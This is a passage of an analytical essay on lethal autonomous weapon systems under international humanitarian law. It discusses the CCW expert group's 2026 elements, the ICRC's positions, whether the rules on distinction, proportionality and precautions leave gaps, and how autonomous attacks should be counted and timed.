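# Autonomous weapons and the gaps in international humanitarian law: supervision, deactivation, predictability and limits on use

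## What autonomous weapons are and which rules of war apply to them

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomatic texts call such a weapon a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). Some weapons that fit this definition have existed for decades, including land mines and the radar-guided guns that warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles.

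International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its general rules apply to all weapons, and in 2019 states reaffirmed that this includes autonomous ones. Apart from the treaties on mines, IHL has no rules specific to autonomous weapons. No treaty sets a general rule on how closely a person must supervise an autonomous weapon after activating it, whether anyone must be able to switch it off, how predictable it must be, or where and for how long it may operate. Governments disagree about whether the existing rules answer these questions well enough.

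States have mostly argued about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, which works by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons (the 2026 elements). The 2026 elements create no new obligations, but they record wording that every delegation could accept.

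### From activation to strike

An anti-vehicle mine is the simplest example of this process. A soldier lays the mine and arms it. This step is called activation, and after it the weapon can strike without further human action. The soldier may be a hundred kilometres away or dead by the time a vehicle arrives. The sensor is a pressure plate, and the mine explodes when the load on the plate passes a threshold. That threshold is the mine's target profile, which is a general description of what should trigger a strike, in terms a sensor can measure.

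Newer weapons go through the same steps with better sensors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, describes them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a target profile, such as the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle combined with its speed and direction. None of this requires artificial intelligence, though some systems use it.

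The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, carries out a longer series of steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, explains that in automatic mode the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input during the engagement.

An autonomous weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that a sensor reading has matched a profile. The ICRC holds that a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and it rejects some advocates' description of the weapon as making a decision. But that person knows less than a soldier who fires a guided missile at a tank, having chosen that tank, in that place, at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon can know the profile, and can set the area and the period in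 which the weapon will be active. Most of the legal difficulty arises because the user will probably not know which object or person will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will hurt.

How much users know about what an autonomous weapon will hit varies widely. A warship's captain does not know which missile the ship's automatic gun will hit, but the gun fires only at objects that come close, and little other than a missile flies at a ship that fast. Someone who launches a weapon to circle over enemy territory for hours in search of a radar knows much less, because they cannot tell which radar will switch on or whether civilians will be beside it at the time.

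### Existing weapons and how armed forces use them

Mines are at the simple end of the range. Next come sensor-fused munitions, which scan the ground below them for a vehicle's signature and fire at what they find. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot at incoming rockets, usually before a crew member could react. Larger air-defence systems can do something similar over much greater distances. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot among systems that can, in certain set conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing each shot.

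The same list includes loitering munitions of the Harpy class. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, flies to an area, waits for an enemy radar to emit, and destroys the emitter by crashing into it. The last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has maintained that a person is always involved in acquiring targets, but the company's promotional material described Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. Outsiders often encounter such contradictions because a weapon's degree of autonomy can depend on a software mode that nobody can see from the ground.

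Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons cautiously so far. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against targets such as missiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes. Mines are the major exception. Armies scattered them with far fewer restraints, and the harm to civilians led states to adopt separate treaties that restrict mines and, for most states, ban anti-personnel mines.

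This account is solid for guns on ships and launchers on tanks, but it is a weaker guide to what forces at war are now doing with small, cheap drones. The source that the ICRC cites for supervised defensive systems dates from 2015, before the drone warfare of the 2020s. The ICRC also has a stake in the account, since it presents several of the limits it wants in a new treaty as "grounded in present practice".

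The ICRC reports that limits on the use of autonomous weapons are loosening in practice, citing swarms, the rapid integration of AI into targeting, and a widening range of targets and situations, including "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. Weapons that forces buy for one kind of target can often hit others. The US Marine Corps has chosen a robotic gun called Bullfrog for its mobile air-defence system. Its maker markets the gun for use against drones, but according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), it can also target people. The Marines may still require an operator's approval before it fires on people, but that limit would lie in orders and settings, which are easier to change than a gun.

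### The ICRC's definition and paragraph 25

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after it is activated. The United States uses nearly the same definition in its Directive 3000.09. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a drone that navigates by itself, or a missile that locks on to a target its operator has already picked, falls outside the definition.

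Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements gives a longer definition. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it from the final report. In this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with other technology, all "operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging" a target, both "in a way that results in loss of life" and with no human operator intervening. None of the convention's 128 parties blocked the wording (party count from Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

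The ICRC's definition has no equivalent of "identifying", a word that delegations argued over for a year. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that, at the September 2025 session, the ICRC worried the word would exclude many systems. A mine's pressure plate, for example, registers weight but does not identify anything. The chair's team nonetheless restored the word in its December 2025 draft. By August 2026, the ICRC was willing to call paragraph 25 of the July draft "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but the chair proposed further changes to the paragraph on 31 August.

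The phrase about loss of life could be misread as exempting a gun built to hit missiles. On 4 September, a few hours before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A system is judged by what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function; the group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them. On this reading, the Marines' gun would count if it can fire on a person without an operator's intervention, whatever its maker sells it for.

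In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category or class of targets, the system itself determines which objects to strike, and a weapon used that way stays within the characterisation. For example, if an officer spots a column of six tanks at a crossroads and sends munitions that divide the six among themselves, the officer has chosen the group. If the officer sends the same munitions to destroy any tanks they come across in a valley, the system chooses which tanks to strike. US policy similarly treats weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023).

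These two understandings are hard to reconcile. The munitions in the example have the same capability at the crossroads as in the valley. If only capability counts, they should be autonomous weapons in both places. If the officer's choice of a group excludes them from that category, then use counts as well. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences "together and consistently" but did not say how. His statement is also only an explanation and not part of the paragraph itself, although no delegation disputed it at that meeting. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak, added that it regards the characterisation as descriptive and open to later revision.

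Sari's objection in EJIL: Talk! concerns a different phrase, "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegations that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a network of many sensors and launchers, the combination that finds and strikes a target may change from one engagement to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. A surveillance sensor might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons. This seems a fair criticism of the drafting, though it matters much less for a mine or a ship's gun, where the weapon's components are obvious.

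### Software that advises people

The ICRC excludes targeting software that advises a human from its definition of autonomous weapons. These "decision support systems" analyse data and propose targets, and a person then decides whether to strike. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional war in which algorithms scan satellite images of enemy territory and, in one month, flag twelve sites of unusual activity as potential targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, states that advanced militaries already use the technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

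Decision-support software differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person intervenes between the software's output and the strike. If the output goes straight to a launcher that fires on it, the software has become part of an autonomous weapon. News coverage often conflates the two, understandably to some extent, since an analyst who approves every suggestion within seconds adds little judgement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), finds that policy on decision support can borrow from the debate on autonomous weapons when it comes to human–machine interaction and accountability, but that decision support also raises distinct problems that the autonomous-weapons talks have barely touched.

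### The rules on attacks and weapons

The most important rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They bind states, armed groups and individuals. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, states that IHL imposes obligations on these, "not on machines". Most of the rules regulate "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is therefore legally an attack. Lawyers disagree, however, about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins and whether several strikes make up one attack or many.

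The rule of **distinction** in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). Article 41 also protects soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

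Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hill may become one by location, a hotel by use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. The hotel can become a civilian object again overnight, so a weapon activated the day before may strike it when it is no longer a lawful target.

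**Indiscriminate attacks.** Article 51(4) bans attacks that are of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC gives the example of a commander activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off.

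**Indiscriminate weapons.** A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use, nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The troop-carrier weapon might not be indiscriminate by nature, since a commander could use it lawfully in an empty desert. Customary law bans indiscriminate weapons (Rule 71 in the ICRC's study of customary law). Article 36 of the Protocol also requires its parties to check whether new weapons are legal before fielding them.

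The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. For a radar-hunting munition, someone has to make the comparison without knowing which radar it will find or what will be near it.

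**Precautions in attack.** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not a lawful one.

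The ICRC concludes from these rules, taken together, that users must judge all possible strikes when they activate the weapon, because they cannot judge a particular strike when it happens. They must consider whoever or whatever may trigger a strike over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

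The position paper then recommends a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and requirements for supervision and deactivation. The paper therefore both interprets present law and argues for new law. States have reason to take the ICRC's interpretations seriously but are not bound by them. The paper also sets aside some large subjects, including accountability, ethics and policing.

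### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, which binds them in wars between states. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties, but they are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Customary law includes the core of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, as well as the bans on indiscriminate attacks and weapons. These customary rules also apply in civil wars, which the Protocol does not cover, and bind armed groups as well as governments.

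One difference between treaty and customary law is how they treat doubt about whether a target is civilian. Article 50(1) requires parties to the Protocol to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The ICRC describes a looser customary standard, which is to assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. The difference would matter to anyone setting the threshold at which a weapon treats an uncertain reading as a match.

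According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September 2026 that it understands the word "must" in the 2026 elements to reflect only the obligations each state already has. It added that it accepted the text without acknowledging that the passages using "must" express settled customary law.

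## Whether existing law leaves gaps

Governments that argue about whether IHL has gaps on autonomous weapons often mean different things by "gap". The term can refer to at least four situations, and evidence that one of them exists often doesn't show that another does.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind of gap is a missing rule, where neither treaty nor custom covers the matter. For example, no general rule of IHL requires a weapon to have an off switch.

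A rule has a missing threshold when it clearly applies but does not specify how much is enough to comply. For example, the ban on indiscriminate weapons certainly covers a munition whose sensor sometimes mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but the ban does not set an acceptable error rate.

The meaning of other rules is disputed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled if it turns out to be unlawful. This could mean that someone must keep watching after the weapon is activated, or only that a person who happens to notice the problem, and can still stop the weapon, must do so.

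Finally, there are unwanted permissions, where the law is clear but critics object to what it allows. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they are surrendering or defenceless, and no rule makes an exception for attacks that a sensor triggers. The view that a machine should never trigger the killing of a person is a serious moral position, but it is an argument for changing the law, and calling the permission a gap suggests an oversight.

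The open questions about autonomous weapons fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Question | Nearest existing rule | Main kind of gap | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision after activation | Precautions in attack | Disputed meaning | No general rule mentions supervision |
| Deactivation | Duty to cancel or suspend an attack | Missing rule on design | The ICRC reads a design requirement into the duty to cancel |
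| Predictability and reliability | Bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks | Missing threshold | The same weapon may be predictable at sea and unpredictable in a town |
| Types of target | Distinction | Unwanted permission, for attacks on soldiers | The ICRC doubts that such attacks can be lawful in practice |
| Time and area | Distinction, proportionality, precautions | Missing threshold | The right limit depends on the surroundings |

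Some of these placements are debatable, especially the one for targets. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. If that is right, much of what critics want to ban is already difficult to do lawfully, and the argument is partly about what the present rules mean.

### Where the list of open questions came from

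The ICRC took about three years to arrive at this list. In April 2016, the ICRC (2016) gave CCW delegates eight characteristics that could affect whether armed forces can use an autonomous weapon lawfully. They included its task, its type of target, its environment, how far it moves, how long it operates, its reliability, and whether people can supervise and deactivate it. The ICRC presented these as factors for a legal assessment and did not describe them as gaps in the law. However, when discussing how states should test such weapons, it asked what level of reliability and predictability was necessary.

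In a 2017 collection from UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, Neil Davison of the ICRC's legal division treated most of the same items as "operational parameters", which designers and commanders can adjust to reduce the risk of a violation. In April 2018, the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* presented them as constraints that law and ethics "may demand" and sorted them into three groups: supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate; predictability and reliability; and limits on tasks, targets, environment, time and area.

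The ICRC appears to have first described them as gaps in March 2019. On 26 March, it told the expert group that legal and ethical considerations demanded these three elements of human control. The next day, the ICRC (2019) told the same group that existing IHL rules "do not provide all the answers" and set out two "key questions". The first was what type and degree of human control IHL requires, including the level of supervision and the limits in time and space. The second was what minimum level of predictability, or maximum level of unpredictability, is tolerable. The ICRC raised deactivation, reliability and types of target only later in the statement, among questions about what law and ethics together might require.

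The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* gave the list its lasting form that October. The list has three questions: what level of human supervision, intervention and ability to deactivate is needed; what minimum level of predictability and reliability a weapon must have in its environment of use; and what constraints are needed on tasks, targets, operational environments, time and geographical scope. Just before these questions, the report states that an autonomous weapon that was unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space would be unlawful. The questions therefore concern the large range of weapons between that one and a closely supervised gun on a ship.

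In March 2019 the ICRC had not yet decided whether states needed to clarify existing law or make new law. By May 2021 it had, and the ICRC (2021) turned the questions into proposals for binding rules. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC reworded its statement about missing answers, writing that existing IHL "does not hold all the answers to the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions" that autonomous weapons raise. It did not follow this with a list of questions, but added that states hold different views about which limits the existing rules imply. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* returned to the older phrase, "does not provide all the answers", and followed it with a call for new binding rules.

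The 2025 wording is easier to defend than the 2019 wording, but it proves less, since no body of law answers every ethical question. The ICRC has meanwhile become more confident about what the law already requires. The position paper argues that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead states to impose many of the limits it recommends. The more of those limits existing law requires, the less a new treaty would add. The ICRC responds that specific rules would still bring clarity and a common understanding among states. That is a good reason to write them, but it addresses disagreements about what the law means, and the 2019 questions were mostly about thresholds the law does not set.

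### The case that there is no gap

Russia made this case briefly in September 2026, the week after the expert group adopted the 2026 elements, at a meeting to prepare the convention's review conference. According to an automatic transcript under the United Nations' title, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia considers IHL "fully applicable" to weapons that use artificial intelligence and sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important for compliance with IHL but would leave the "forms and methods" of control to each state.

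No one in the debate disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the established rules cover past, present and future weapons, and the ICRC agrees that they are "technology neutral". The rule of distinction therefore binds a state even when it uses a weapon the drafters had never seen, such as a loitering munition. But a rule can apply to a weapon and still leave much about its use unsettled. A law that requires motorists to drive at a reasonable speed applies to every car, including future models, but does not specify whether 90 kilometres an hour is legal.

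Defenders of the present law can answer that the vagueness is deliberate. Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" allow one rule to govern both a naval battle and a street fight, while a fixed figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. A crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot supervise each shot as closely as an officer can a munition that circles for hours. US policy relies on the same kind of standard in Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, explains that this standard reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. The paper adds that armed forces have already used autonomy sensibly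 to identify and select targets and to determine when to engage them.

This is a strong argument against fixed numbers, but a weaker one against giving the standards any further content, because it depends on whoever applies a standard being able to see the situation. A commander deciding whether the harm from an airstrike would be excessive can consider the particular target and village. With an autonomous weapon, an engineer may have to settle part of the question years earlier, by choosing how closely a sensor reading must match the target profile before the weapon fires. Someone has to choose that number even if the law does not set one, and outsiders will rarely learn what it was.

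The United States also sees unresolved questions. At the September meeting, it said the group needed more time to elaborate "how existing IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons systems" and to work out when and how states should review modified weapons. Russia supports further talks too, but sees no case for new restrictions.

Russia also made a humanitarian argument, telling the meeting that autonomous weapons already offer large advantages in reducing the kind of harm IHL is meant to prevent. If so, an overly broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In a related point, India asked that any future framework not stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research.

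In 2021 the ICRC objected that this line of argument wrongly compares how well machines and humans comply with IHL, since humans are using the weapon in both cases. The ICRC would instead compare people who choose their weapons' targets with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. It concludes that autonomy makes it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.

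The ICRC makes the better comparison, but its conclusion does not hold for every weapon. Gunners who shell a wood where enemy tanks are hiding may destroy the farm next to it, while munitions that search the wood for a tank's signature might leave the farm standing. The result depends on the weapon, the place and what the attacker would otherwise have used. The ICRC adds in its June 2026 paper that civilians have suffered widespread devastation in the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts. This is a reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but the harm had many causes, and the paper does not separate out the effect of autonomy.

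Solid evidence that autonomous weapons have a humanitarian benefit would be a reason to draft any new rules carefully, but it would not show that existing law is complete. States have drafted such careful rules before. As the ICRC points out, the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not prohibit anti-vehicle mines or lasers used against equipment.

### The case that there is a gap

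The ICRC's central legal argument is that the rules depend on human judgement. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and both distinction and proportionality require judgements about particular circumstances. An autonomous weapon may strike long after anyone last considered those circumstances. The ICRC's October 2019 report held that combatants must make these judgements "reasonably proximate in time to the attack", and that any assumptions made in planning must remain valid until the attack takes place.

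It is more plausible that a person must make the judgement, and that it must still hold when the weapon strikes, than that a person must exercise judgement at the moment of the strike. The latter requirement would be too strong, because attackers already judge proportionality in advance, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour or more without anyone reconsidering its target. The ICRC itself now places the assessment at activation.

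But the weaker claim does not obviously reveal a gap. If the law presupposes human judgement, then using a weapon that makes such judgement impossible is already unlawful, and states do not need a new rule. Davison's chapter for UNODA similarly argues that some human control is inherent in the rules and that this may limit how much autonomy is lawful. Some lawyers do not accept even this. The proceedings of a round table at the San Remo institute IIHL, which teaches IHL to military officers, include one argument that the law requires significant human control and another that it does not. Even if the law does require human judgement, it sets no threshold for how old that judgement may be when the weapon strikes, or for how large an area it may cover.

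Austria is more concerned that states interpret the law differently. At the September meeting it warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law. SIPRI (2023) had already found the interpretation of the rules unclear or disputed in some respects. Russia's proposal to let each state decide the forms of human control would entrench these differences.

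However, states have always read parts of IHL differently, and armies have coped. According to the ICRC's position paper, some states, including Canada and the United States, regard a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while others, including France and Belgium, regard it as a surrender. Soldiers who see a white flag can hold their fire and see what happens next. Someone who programs a weapon to respond to one would have to choose a meaning in advance, and the weapon would apply it every time. Autonomy therefore makes existing disagreements like this one harder to resolve on the spot.

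A new treaty would reduce such differences only if its wording were more specific than the rules it supplements, but negotiating by consensus tends to make wording less specific. Austria complained that the 2026 elements had lost important paragraphs after a few delegations brought last-minute changes. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France named other omissions, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. States could sign a treaty based on these elements and still interpret it differently.

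Advocates of new rules also point to mines. The general rules of IHL already covered them, but states found that those rules did not protect civilians well enough and added the mine treaties. A sceptic can reply that the problem was compliance, because the harm came from armies that ignored the general rules. Both accounts are probably partly true. An army that scattered mines across farmland may well have broken the general rules, but its lawyers could argue about what had been feasible or excessive. A rule that requires a fence, or one that bans the mine, leaves much less room for such arguments.

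States do not need to find a gap in existing law before they make a weapons treaty. The ICRC notes that they have restricted weapons that the general rules would not have prohibited in every situation, after weighing military usefulness against humanitarian and other risks. One of its preferred precedents is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, but the ICRC itself says that full compliance was possible because armies had not yet fielded the lasers when states adopted the protocol, whereas many armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades. The precedent is therefore more relevant to types that armies do not yet rely on, such as autonomous weapons that target people.

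### What the Martens Clause can add

Where no treaty covers a case, lawyers often turn to the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under its modern form, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in such cases remain protected by customary law, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, contain similar wording, so the clause also matters for states outside the Protocol.

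The clause's clearest effect, as Davison explains, is to prevent the assumption that anything the law does not explicitly prohibit is permitted. A government cannot claim that it is free to release a weapon nobody can stop just because no treaty requires an off switch. It must still show that the weapon complies with customary law. When a rule has two plausible meanings, the clause can also give lawyers a reason to prefer the one that protects people better.

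How much further the Martens Clause goes is controversial. On a modest reading, it confirms that custom still binds states where no treaty rule applies. A more ambitious reading treats humanity and public conscience as legal standards in their own right, so a weapon could be unlawful solely because it violates them. No international court has outlawed a weapon on that basis alone. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology but did not derive a ban on nuclear weapons from it.

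Public conscience is also hard to establish. Davison wrote in 2017 of "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons that place the use of force beyond human control, citing an earlier ICRC statement and two open letters published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. One of the letters came from researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics. These sources show that many specialists were worried, but not what the public in most countries thinks. It is also unclear how a court should weigh public opinion against the positions of governments that disagree with it.

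The ICRC has been fairly careful with the Martens Clause. In March 2019 it said that public conscience "may demand" limits or prohibitions, for example on anti-personnel systems or on use where civilians are present. It offered this as a reason for states to make law and did not claim that the law already contains those limits. The 2025 position paper leaves the clause outside its scope.

The clause does little to fill in missing thresholds, since nobody can derive from it an acceptable error rate or the number of hours a munition may circle. It is also a weak basis for prohibiting attacks that the law permits but critics think it should not, because it concerns cases that treaties do not cover, and the treaties do cover attacks on enemy soldiers. Critics can reply that the treaties' drafters had in mind attacks by people who choose whom to shoot, and that a strike triggered by a sensor is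 a new case. This reply has some force, but it depends on showing that the existing rules do not already cover such strikes, and most governments and the ICRC hold that they do.

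## What counts as one attack, and when it begins

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone over a valley at noon to search for enemy armoured vehicles and destroy any it finds. By six o'clock it has destroyed three. Distinction, proportionality and most of the precautions in Article 57 apply to "attacks", so it matters whether the officer launched one attack or three, and whether an attack began at noon or only when a vehicle triggered a strike.

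The phrase "acts of violence against the adversary", which is how Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines attacks, could describe a single shot or an afternoon of shelling, so it gives little help in deciding what counts as one attack. Lawyers can leave this vague for most weapons because a person picks the target shortly before hitting it. But an autonomous weapon can strike hours after the human decision, and can strike many times after one activation.

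The number of attacks affects how often someone has to apply the law. SIPRI's *Compliance with IHL in the Development and Use of AWS* (2023) explains that each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. The number also determines which deaths and military gains the user must compare. The starting time affects whether an investigator should judge the officer by what they could know at noon or at five. However attacks are counted or timed, the parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians in all their military operations, but that duty is much less specific than the rules on attacks.

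### Three readings of "attack"

The broadest reading treats the whole operation as one attack, from activation until the weapon shuts down or runs out of ammunition. The best argument for this reading is that a person makes only one decision. The reading also resembles how armed forces treat some other weapons, since gunners do not assess each shell in a barrage separately.

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the expert group, comes close to this whole-operation reading. It says that a single firing "might only be one part of an 'attack'". In one example, a commander switches on a defence against rockets that nobody has yet fired. The paper weighs the risk to civilians from activating the weapon against the expected military advantage once, for everything the weapon may go on to do. But it never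 states that a whole operation is one attack, and it adds that "mere activation" might not be an attack at all. This gives commanders a lot of flexibility and makes their decisions hard for an outside investigator to assess.

The whole-operation reading sets no natural limit on an attack. A weapon guarding a border might stay active for a month, and its user would have made only one assessment for the whole month. According to SIPRI, the advocacy group Article 36 argues that an attack must have some boundaries, or the structure of the law breaks down.

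The ICRC instead treats each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires several times at once. It holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the officer in the valley launched three attacks at noon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon then operates without further human input.

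The ICRC also relies on the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies to mine-laying several rules that normally govern attacks. It bans indiscriminate placement, for example, and requires advance warning to civilians where circumstances permit. Gaeta, writing on war crimes, argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always performs the material act of a prohibited attack, even when the weapon engages something the user did not intend. This gives some support for tying the attack to something a person does, but it does not settle how many attacks the person has launched.

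The ICRC's reading has odd results. Suppose a ship's crew turns on its automatic gun on Monday. If no missile ever comes, the crew has attacked nobody, but if three come on Friday, the crew unknowingly began three attacks on Monday. This is probably harmless, because the crew had to make the same assessment on Monday in either case. The analogy with mines has weaknesses too. States wrote a special rule about placing mines, which may suggest that the ordinary word "attack" did not clearly cover placing them. A mine also explodes only once, so it is a poor guide to counting the strikes of a weapon that fires repeatedly.

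One can also read each engagement as an attack that begins only when the target triggers it. SIPRI treats the application of force as the latest point at which an attack has arguably begun. The earliest point it suggests is when the activated weapon starts comparing sensor data with a target profile, which for a drone could be an hour after launch. SIPRI does not attribute the trigger reading to any particular state or scholar, but the American remark about mere activation is compatible with it. Some participants at SIPRI's 2022 workshop went further and held that "every shot is an attack".

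The trigger reading fits the words of Article 49 most literally, since nothing violent happens while the drone is still searching. It also matches the test for a military objective, which depends on the circumstances at the time. Its weakness is that if the rules on attacks applied only from the moment of the strike, they would require a judgement that nobody is there to make. A defender can answer that planning always comes before an attack, so Article 57 already binds "those who plan or decide upon" it, whenever the attack begins. This seems right, and it makes the starting time less important than how many attacks there are.

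In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes treating engagements that are close together in time and space as one attack. Kwik argues that counting each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as one would permit extensive autonomous activity.

The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates Kwik's method with a commander who activates a weapon twice. At noon it fires seven shots at four tanks in a platoon, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting shots gives 13 attacks, counting targets gives eight, counting activations gives two, and Kwik's method gives five. The institute leaves readers to work out why the answer is five, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, and the tanks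 on separate routes count as one each.

Soldiers might well describe the day the same way. But "close" has no numerical threshold, and a commander and a critic could easily disagree about whether two tanks 400 metres and ten minutes apart are close.

The GGE on LAWS drafts do not settle what counts as one attack. The draft of 18 December 2025 prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack" cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft contains the same prohibition. The December draft also directs states to limit the "number of engagements", which might imply that one attack can contain several engagements, but the draft does not define "attack".

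### Three strikes in six hours

The choice of reading affects proportionality most clearly. Suppose intelligence reports let the officer in the valley foresee all three strikes before launching the drone. The first vehicle is a tank in open country, where the officer expects no civilian deaths. The second is a tank passing a farm, where the officer expects one. Both tanks are leading an enemy advance. The third vehicle is an armoured carrier that has broken down outside a bakery, where the officer expects six civilian deaths. The enemy is repairing it slowly, so destroying it would bring only a small military advantage.

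IHL does not specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a given vehicle. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept one death to destroy a tank leading an advance, but not six to destroy the carrier.

| Reading | Number of attacks | When they begin | What the officer compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | One | Noon | Seven deaths against the value of all three vehicles | May be lawful |
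| ICRC | Three | All at noon | Zero, one and six deaths, each against one vehicle | Third is excessive |
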